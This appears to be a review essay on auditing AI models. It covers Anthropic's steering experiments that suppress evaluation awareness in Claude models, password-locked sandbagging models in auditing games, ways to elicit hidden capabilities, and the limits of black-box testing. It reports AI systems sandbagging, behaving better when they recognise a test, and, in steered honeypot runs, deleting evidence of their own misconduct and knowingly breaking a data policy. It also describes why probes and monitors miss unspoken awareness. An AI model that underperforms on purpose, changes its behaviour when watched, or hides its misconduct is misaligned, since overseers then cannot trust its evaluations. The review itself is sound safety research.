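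Comparing requests two at a time can miss an information gap. Suppose three requests look the same to the controller. Asking or assisting is right for the first, asking or refusing for the second, and refusing or assisting for the third. Any two share a suitable response, but no response suits all three. Li and Shen prove that with m possible responses, whenever no response suits every request in a set, the set contains a group of at most m requests with the same conflict. With three responses, an auditor therefore has to check groups of up to three.

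On 96 test cases from policy areas not used for fitting, the information gap was 0.117 with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another, even when the controller also received the text of the policy. On an earlier sample of 80 cases, which included areas used for fitting, both gaps were about 0.035. Two on/off features can take only four combinations, so richer inputs might do much better. But the method is less informative for detailed inputs, because if every test case has a slightly different activation, a rule that memorises them all has no information gap but may be useless on new cases.

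LiSeCo's decision at each layer depends on a single number, the probe score. If a medical question and an insult had the same score but only the insult needed an edit, no limit would make the controller edit the insult and not the question. That would require a different probe or additional information.

### Proofs about what a model outputs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their knowledge of a model's internals to prove bounds on its outputs. They trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head, no feedforward part, and about 8,300 weights, roughly a millionth as many as Llama-3-8B.

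There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the head copies it to the output.

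Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof doesn't have to check every mixture of numbers. For the input (10, 20, 50, 30), it can check only simpler sequences that keep 50 as the largest number and 30 as the last, and fill the remaining places with copies of numbers from the input. If the model answers all of these correctly, it must also answer the original correctly. If any check fails, the proof counts the original input as an error.

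Even shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates. The table gives the average accuracy that several kinds of proof establish.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified sequences | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use worst-case estimates for more of the model | 70.2% | about 2 million |
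| Same, but estimate linked parts separately | 34.9% | about 2 million |
| Use a crude error estimate for one approximated part | 0.0003% | about 2 million |

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% is an example of how worst-case estimates lose information. Suppose a model's lead for the right answer is f + g, where both parts depend on the same number y. When y is 0, f is 0 and g is 10. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is 0, so the lead is 10 in both cases. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only a lead of 0 + 0 = 0, so it can't show that the model is right. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the worst cases.

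If LiSeCo's probe measures the wrong thing, the guarantee about its score still holds, but an auditor learns nothing from it about the text. A misunderstanding of part of the model instead lowers the accuracy that Gross and colleagues can prove, because they have to assume the worst about that part, but the bound remains true. They also found that, for proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified description matched the model more closely.

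An attacker could still look for inputs that make the model fail, because the 95.31% bound on average accuracy allows up to about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. But the proof checks inputs in groups, so the auditor can identify the ones it has verified and could restrict the model to those.

### Why the bounds loosen as models grow

Approximation errors can add up across the many components of a large model. Suppose 100 components each add an error of 0.1, which can be positive or negative. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case the total is 10, and a proof must allow for that unless it shows that the errors partly cancel.

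Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. They could approximate the combined matrix that determines attention with little error. But when they approximated each of its component matrices separately, the worst-case bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. They suspect that there may often be no short explanation for why errors don't build up across layers, in which case understanding the model better wouldn't help. They suggest, as one option, replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases, but an auditor couldn't rely on such estimates against someone searching for an atypical case.

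Gross and colleagues also tested the method on another 604 models with different numbers of inputs, but left larger models, with feedforward layers and layer normalisation, to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs. It treats the method mainly as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

A proof for a larger model would also need a precise definition of a correct answer. The largest of four numbers is easy to check, but no comparable formula determines whether an answer is harmful. A proof about harmful text would probably have to rely on a classifier's labels, and could then guarantee only that the classifier labels few answers as harmful.

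## Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude models

Developers can't yet prove bounds on what a large model writes, so they rely mainly on behavioural tests. These tests can mislead if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Before the AI company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it used steering to find out how much of the model's good behaviour depended on evaluation awareness. The model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on its testing, gives the results. As far as Anthropic knew, this was the first time anyone had audited a frontier model's internals before release.

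Anthropic had noticed that models rarely did anything harmful after saying they were in a test. An evaluator could discard the runs in which a model says this and score the rest, but a model that recognises a test without saying so might still behave better than it would in deployment.

### Comparing snapshots from training

Anthropic compared the final Sonnet 4.5 model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. For both models, Anthropic then averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the same test sets and ranked the features by how much that average had grown.

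Four features that ranked in the top ten on at least one test of misaligned behaviour seemed related to evaluation awareness. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". It based the labels on the texts that activate each feature and the tokens the feature makes more likely. For example, the feature for fake or suspicious content makes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely.

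The clearest evidence comes from the synthetic honeypots, scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave while it works as an agent. Anthropic measured the features on the honeypot prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have activated them. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and the changes on random chat questions mostly concerned conversation formatting.

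On the honeypots, training strengthened features for cautious refusals and for harmful how-to requests, as well as the recognition of tests. It weakened two features, one for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment really improved.

A second method compared the scores that two models give to each possible next token. If z is the score in Sonnet 4.5 and z₀ the score in an earlier model, the amplified score is

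z + α(z − z₀).

A token that scores 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in Claude Sonnet 4 gets an amplified score of 3 at α = 1. The amplified model explicitly identified honeypots as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, it did so even though Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test. Sonnet 4.5's scores may therefore contain signs of awareness that don't appear in its text.

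### Fourteen vectors and three tests

Anthropic chose fourteen vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features. These were the four above and six found in other ways, including a feature for living in a simulation or dream. The other four vectors came from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted a description of an AI being tested through a simulated conversation with a description of an AI having a conversation with a user.

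To inhibit a vector, Anthropic steered in the opposite direction at every token position. It tuned the strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that didn't badly degrade the text, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The table shows the results on three tests.

| Test | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
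|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often, but most led to misaligned actions in 5% of runs or fewer. Even with the most effective vector, the model misbehaved in 9% of runs, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. With 100 prompts, however, the true rate behind that 9% could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, so the comparison doesn't establish that the steered model is safer than Sonnet 4. The difference is much clearer on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of runs and the steered model in one or a few of 50.

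As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused a misaligned action. This is good evidence that the chosen features had effects that random steering doesn't. It is weaker evidence for the vectors made from prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't standardise their lengths, and some may have steered the model more strongly than the random features did.

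An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final model. It mentioned tests less often even without steering, and almost every steering vector reduced those mentions to zero. Its misaligned actions also rose more, and with some vectors they exceeded Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic's statement that no steered setting was worse than its older models therefore applies only to the final snapshot.

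Anthropic also steered the final model during automated behavioural audits, in which another AI model sets up a scenario and interacts with the model being tested over several turns. It used 50 scenarios and a lower steering strength, because the model degraded more easily in long conversations. Inhibiting the feature for fake or suspicious content, or the vector for fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than inhibiting random features did. This behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the model didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. No steering setting made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

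### Awareness and behaviour without steering

These experiments don't show how much the features affect the model when nobody edits it. To find out, Anthropic took ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and tested whether the four features from the snapshot comparison could predict which of the 1,000 answers were misaligned. It used the earlier snapshot because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention tests.

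Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. They predicted it even less well when Anthropic measured them on the prompts alone. The features therefore account for only a small part of the natural variation in behaviour. Some of that variation comes from random sampling, which no measurement of the prompt could predict.

Steering a feature can have a strong effect even if the feature plays only a weak role in ordinary behaviour. Shih and colleagues' successful steering vectors, for instance, were far longer than the natural difference they were meant to reproduce. To compare the two kinds of evidence properly, an auditor would have to know how much each feature normally varies between prompts and steer by about that amount.

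### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a more uniform method for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic took four vectors from contrasting prompts and both measured and inhibited them at every layer. At strength 1, a vector was as long as an average activation in the middle layer. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled or unusual outputs negligible.

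Small edits at successive layers can add up in the residual stream. In a model with 40 layers, 40 edits in the same direction, each a tenth as long as an average activation, would add up to four times that activation's length if no layer counteracted them. The actual total depends on how the directions differ between layers and how much of each edit later layers cancel.

The random controls also came from contrasting prompts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In the automated audits, only the vector that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. Inhibiting it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

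Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts (the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation) increased most. Unprompted deception and the model's attempts to preserve itself or gain power rose less. On separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Sycophancy and cooperation with an instruction to mislead users also stayed near zero with every vector.

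Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes the same procedure with three new vectors. Anthropic derived them by contrasting prompts in which an agent did or didn't recognise a test, prompts that did or didn't indicate monitoring, and prompts in which an agent did or didn't behave differently when observed. Steering with each vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, with slightly different scenarios from those in its main audit.

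The table compares the steered models with other Claude models that Anthropic hadn't steered, all in the automated audits.

| Steered model | Vectors tried | Misaligned behaviour compared with unsteered models |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | No worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | Worse than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, better than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | Better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

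In each case, Anthropic reduced evaluation awareness in the newer model but not in the older models it was compared with. Opus 4.5 might also have behaved worse with the same edit, so the result for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the newer model is less safe in deployment. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview are more reassuring, because those models did no worse than older ones even with their awareness reduced.

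In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Its internal representations also seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far but considers the trend worth watching closely. The better a model distinguishes tests from real use, the more an edit has to change to remove that distinction.

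### How much awareness remains after the edit

A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Anthropic checked this in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail test and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness. It also substantially reduced the awareness detected by the oracle, but that rate remained fairly high.

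Counting an answer as aware when the oracle flags any one token probably inflates that rate. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of answers from a model with no awareness. But false alarms alone wouldn't explain why the rate fell under steering, so steering probably removed some unspoken awareness, though it is unclear how much remained.

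Testing such detection methods requires a model whose awareness is known. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built one from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that write the section sign, §, in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep both the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign in the final answer then labels awareness that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

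Donnelly and colleagues tried to change how often the sign appears, with a sentence in the system prompt and with a steering vector. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign for harmful requests (HarmBench), exam questions (MMLU), reasoning problems (BBH) and real users' conversations (WildChat).

| Condition | HarmBench | MMLU | BBH | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about the setting | 5.0 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 14.8 |
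| Prompt: this is an evaluation | 94.3 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| Vector towards evaluation | 40.8 | 99.9 | 62.6 | 37.5 |
| Prompt: this is not an evaluation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prompt: this is deployment | 3.3 | 98.3 | 61.0 | 7.6 |
| Vector towards deployment | 0.2 | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.9 |

Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation nearly eliminated the sign everywhere, while the vector left it in 90.6% of answers to exam questions. But telling the model that it was in deployment had less effect than the vector, perhaps because a deployed model can still be in an evaluation. Prompts have an advantage in this comparison, since the model learned a rule about evaluations from text and the prompt states directly whether that rule applies.

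The result on exam questions matters to auditors because, if a vector leaves most of the recognition in place, unchanged behaviour doesn't show that awareness had no influence. Donnelly and colleagues also found that auditors couldn't rely on current tools to check. They scored each tool by AUROC on four sets of prompts, using activations from before the sign appeared. The best median scores were 0.661 for a probe, 0.632 for an activation oracle, and 0.717 for a version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words.

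The direction that worked best for steering had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The three others made from contrasting prompts, including one taken from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Donnelly and colleagues built every tool on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the sign meant, but this may have made the tools less accurate on the retrained model.

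Their model also responds to different cues from the ones that matter most in the Claude audits. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. For prompts whose intent the original model had found suspicious, the correlation was −0.09. An exam question with four options is easy to recognise by its format, while a honeypot is usually recognisable by the implausible temptation it offers. The tools might work better or worse on awareness of honeypots, and results from a single trained model aren't enough to tell which.

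How often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute for these tools. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A vector that reduces such mentions could also have changed mainly what the model says, rather than whether it recognizes a test.

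### Three explanations for the extra misbehaviour

If inhibition removes some evaluation awareness and the model then misbehaves more, the simplest explanation is that the test now shows how the model would behave in deployment. Anthropic's discussion of Opus 4.6 offers a second explanation, that checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The model would then run the same check on suspicious requests from real users, so suppressing it would make the model look more dangerous in the test than it is in deployment. A third explanation is that the edit damages the model's general reasoning.

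Several controls test whether steering damaged the models in general. Random vectors caused little or no misbehaviour, and in Opus 4.6 the awareness vectors did not significantly affect performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Anthropic used these questions mainly to look for sandbagging, but the results also suggest that steering left the model's knowledge intact.

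These controls can't rule out damage to more specific abilities. For example, deciding what to do with incriminating files takes more deliberation than answering a biology question. Random vectors may also understate the damage from a meaningful one, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models are somewhat more sensitive to directions that represent concepts.

Anthropic raises this possibility for one of its Sonnet 4.5 honeypots. The model plays an AI assistant that has been sharing its company's proprietary techniques with students, and it learns that a coming compliance scan could expose its misconduct. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. With the testing vector inhibited, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that unsteered models usually reason aloud before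 such an act, so steering may have made the model tend to take every available action, or impaired its reasoning.

Another transcript, however, is hard to explain as confusion or as a failure to notice misuse. With the feature for fake or suspicious content inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on private data marked "Do Not Use". Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was violating the data policy and gave the competition as its reason, so in this case it still recognised the rule it was breaking.

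It is harder to tell whether steering reveals how Claude behaves in deployment or removes a cue it uses to recognise misuse. Random vectors don't help, since both explanations predict that awareness vectors will have a larger effect. Cooperation with misuse rose most in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while sabotage and blackmail hardly changed in Opus 4.6. This pattern fits the lost-cue explanation well, but it could also mean that Claude is more willing to help with misuse in deployment and has little tendency to commit sabotage anywhere.

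The vectors may also mix the two concepts. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to encode ethical behaviour directly, since the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. But a feature that promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" could plausibly help a model notice a scam as well as a staged scenario, so inhibiting it might make the model more trusting of everyone.

A useful control would steer the model on realistic harmful requests that it doesn't treat as tests. If the vector only removes evaluation awareness, it should have little effect on these requests. If cooperation with misuse rises as much as it does on requests the model treats as tests, the vector must be affecting something else, such as the model's judgement of the request. This would reveal pernicious divergence even if the steered activations looked natural.

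In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models aware of being tested may change their behaviour to give researchers what they seem to want, rather than to hide their own goals. They steered GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at layer 11 with two groups of autoencoder features. The sycophancy features concerned evaluators' expectations, performing for an audience and ratings, while the scheming features concerned detection, protecting goals and the effects of training.

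Baek and colleagues then gave the model 100 programming requests, half written in the style of AI researchers and half in the style of ordinary users. In the system prompt, they asked it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, if it suspected an evaluation. They scored awareness by how accurately the type hints separated the two styles. Sycophancy features raised the score about as much as scheming features did.

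An auditor therefore can't infer scheming from a vector's effect on evaluation awareness. But the experiment covers only one small model, and the score measures how well that model distinguishes two writing styles, not how strongly it believes it is being tested. Baek and colleagues say their results don't rule out scheming. Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5 and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

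### Whether a steered test can stand in for deployment

A steered test would be a good substitute for deployment if steering gave the model the activations it has in real use. Anthropic sets the steering strength by how much the model tolerates, not by how closely its activations match those in deployment. Measurements from Mythos Preview suggest that this difference matters. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness with a tool that describes activations in words. In automated audit scenarios that didn't mention evaluation or monitoring, the tool found some form of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In internal deployment, it found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%.

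Most audit turns therefore contained little awareness to remove, but the vectors act on every token. Suppose awareness measures 4 in a turn the model recognises as a test, and 0 in other turns and in deployment. Subtracting 4 makes the recognised turn match deployment but moves the others to −4, which never occurs in deployment. A controller like LiSeCo could avoid this by editing only activations above a limit taken from deployment. But it would need an accurate probe, and Anthropic found its own probe for evaluation awareness noisy and only weakly related to the descriptions in words.

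Matching the awareness level wouldn't make the rest of the scenario realistic either. The model would still be reading invented emails about an invented company, and its other activations would reflect that. Real deployments also involve long projects, unusual tools and user requests that no evaluator thought of.

A steered test may overstate the risk of misbehaviour in deployment if the edit impairs the model's reasoning or removes a cue that the model would use to guard against real misuse. It may understate the risk if the model still recognises the test, or if the scenarios omit the situations in which it would misbehave. A rate of 8–9% on steered honeypots is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on that risk, and a rate of zero would not support a suppression claim about real users' prompts.

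Anthropic similarly concludes in its Sonnet 4.5 assessment that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests is unlikely to be enough, and that evaluators also need to see the model "acting, in its ordinary way, in a fully realistic scenario". It calls developing such scenarios a central but solvable problem.

Steering can help with that work by identifying poor tests. If inhibiting awareness changes the results of one scenario much more than another's, the first is a good candidate to make more realistic. Evaluators can then run the new version on the unedited model, whose behavior is direct evidence about the model that people will use.

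## Internal and behavioural tests compared on sandbagging models

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which was the worry behind the Claude audits, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do. A model that sandbagged on questions about biological weapons would look safer than it is, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards. Internal tests are appealing here because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

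### Five models and two teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models and a blue team try to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The red team password-locked the sandbaggers, training them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, showing that it still had the hidden ability. The benign models could score at most 5 points below the models they came from.

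The blue team didn't know the passwords. It could compare each model only with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for the three benign models.

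| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have been right about three, but would have missed both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence. The team's correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence, since it was most suspicious of Oak's performance on a set of reasoning problems where Oak wasn't sandbagging.

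### Reading transcripts and trying prompts

In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. For the final game, the red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave some models harmless quirks to confuse detectors. The blue team then found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and named it the only model that should be deployed. It was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had expected a more capable model, so it mistook Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

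The blue team also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, expecting the sandbaggers to improve most. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, helped the benign models at least as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

Asking the models directly also has problems. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how Cedar, Oak and several ordinary models answered 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, which the red team used to build both sandbaggers, falsely confessed on three questions, and Llama-3.1-8B on six. Three other open models made no false confessions. A "yes" from Cedar or Oak would be weak evidence of sandbagging, because the original model sometimes says "yes" too.

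### Why the blue team didn't trust its probes

The probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. To train them, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and recorded the activations. On many tasks, Cedar's deception scores were higher than in ordinary conversations and higher than the trusted model's. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained when they compared only correct answers or only incorrect ones, so the probe wasn't just detecting mistakes. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, with higher deception scores in the games Cedar played correctly.

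The blue team couldn't confirm during the game that the probes were measuring deception. The probes also fired on quirks such as double negatives, in both Oak and the benign Baobab, and the team couldn't separate these false alarms from a real signal. When the team told Oak to sandbag as a check, one probe's scores didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set.

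That comparison set is hard for any auditor to choose. It should resemble the test, because a change of topic could move the scores. But the more it resembles the test, the more likely the model is to sandbag there too, which would raise the baseline and hide the signal. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained new probes on sandbagging itself. These did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak.

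### Training on one correct answer

The blue team's most effective method was to train each model, separately for each task, on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. The team trained for many passes over that solution and kept the highest-scoring version of the model. On every task where Cedar was sandbagging, this training raised its score above its score with the password. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

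Oak's password raised its score on those puzzles by only 13 points, so the training probably also improved Oak's performance in other ways. Benign models improved too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on a set of difficult science questions and the trusted Llama model gaining 10 on some of the reasoning problems. Keeping the highest-scoring version also favours lucky results. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was holding back.

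Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If a developer only wants to know what a model can do, it doesn't matter whether training stopped deliberate underperformance or fixed an ordinary weakness. But the developer needs a correct solution for the task in question. Training Cedar on one task raised its scores on most others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the hacking puzzles. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests revealed no hidden ability in either.

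### Steering with a known honest state

Taylor and colleagues suggest steering as a further test but did not try it on the models. Their closest method was adding random noise to the weights, which sometimes disrupts sandbagging. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of about 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and about 4% on other tasks. This difference is too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

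Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, steered other password-locked models. An earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, had found that adding a steering vector failed to bring out hidden abilities while fine-tuning succeeded. Le and colleagues instead replace the activation's component along a direction v of length one:

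h' = h − (h·v)v + tv.

Here v is the difference-of-means direction between honest and sandbagging runs, and t is the average component along v in the honest runs. Directional ablation is the special case t = 0.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the component was −28 when the model was sandbagging and 68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the component about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is below this threshold, and recovered only 26% of the accuracy lost to sandbagging. An auditor who tried strengths only up to the halfway point would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

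Setting the component to its honest value at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy lost on multiple-choice questions in all eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Using a random direction instead recovered none of it. On three models released with the earlier benchmark, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

The steering edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. If the edited model answers new questions far better than chance, its weights must already have contained the knowledge, even if the steered activations are unnatural. Steered misbehaviour in the Claude audits is harder to interpret, because an edit that changes a model's choices might create the behaviour instead of revealing it.

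But Le and colleagues needed matching examples of honest and sandbagging behaviour to find the steering direction. Two to five pairs were enough, and they obtained the honest half by supplying the password or asking for honest answers. The blue team had no password, and asking for honest answers didn't work on Cedar. The direction also depends on how the sandbagging arose, since one found by telling a model to sandbag didn't work on models trained to sandbag. The method failed altogether on models that had also gone through representation rerouting, a form of training that redirects activations each time the model runs. If steering fails to recover an ability, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

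### Passwords and real sandbagging

Researchers know when a password-locked model is sandbagging, but password-locking may produce an unusual kind of sandbagger. The red team trained its models directly to underperform under certain conditions, so the models never had to decide when to do it. A model that sandbagged to achieve some goal might have to reason about when and how, and an auditor who could read that reasoning might catch it. Its activations might also represent the deception more clearly than those of a model trained to imitate a weaker one.

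Real sandbaggers could also be harder to deal with. A model with a goal to protect might perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, so one correct solution might not be enough. Le and colleagues tested a less artificial case, without a password, by rewarding a model for answering wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Their edit recovered 95% to 101% of the lost accuracy in three model families, but the researchers had chosen the behaviour and knew when it would occur.

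The auditing game was also small, with one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial. Both final sandbaggers came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from the game.

### Why black-box tests give a lower bound

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the general case for examining a model's internals. At the time, outside auditors of the leading private models could usually only send prompts and read answers. Casper and colleagues argued that such auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and that the results reflect those guesses. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

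Let H(x) be the harmfulness of a model's answer to input x. If S is the set of inputs an auditor tries and X is the set of all inputs, then

max H(x) over S ≤ max H(x) over X.

If the worst of 1,000 tested answers scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the worst possible answer scores at least 0.4 and may score 1. Better prompts can raise this lower bound, but they can't establish an upper bound below 1.

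*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing on the ground that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over a steered test, which measures an edited model. However, a black-box test shows the model's behaviour only on the inputs tried, and sandbagging exploits this limit. Cedar's poor answers showed how it responded to the prompts it received, but did not predict how it would answer when given the password.

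Che and colleagues propose testing models under harsher conditions than they will meet in use. In what they call model tampering attacks, they change a model's activations or weights and then measure its behaviour. Leaving the model unchanged is a permitted edit, so the worst result over all edits and inputs is at least as bad as the worst over inputs alone. An auditor who could find that overall worst case would have an upper bound on how badly the unedited model can behave under any prompt.

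A real search may not find the worst combination of edit and prompt. Suppose the worst prompt produces a harm score of 0.6 in the unmodified model, and the worst combination produces 0.9. If the auditor's tampering attack reaches only 0.5, it underestimates even the danger from prompts alone. Experiments have to establish whether tampering attacks are strong enough to avoid this mistake.

### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

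Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train versions of Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions per method at different points in training and added one existing model, for a total of 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

Representation rerouting, the training that defeated Le and colleagues' edits, best balanced removing hazardous knowledge with keeping other abilities. It cut accuracy on biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Most of the knowledge was evidently still easy to restore, which testing with prompts alone would have missed.

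Attacks on activations were useful mainly for prediction, since models that were more vulnerable to them also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Removing weights and fine-tuning on harmless text predicted vulnerability similarly. Che and colleagues used results from four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

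Fine-tuning on biology papers gave the more cautious estimates. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the research team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

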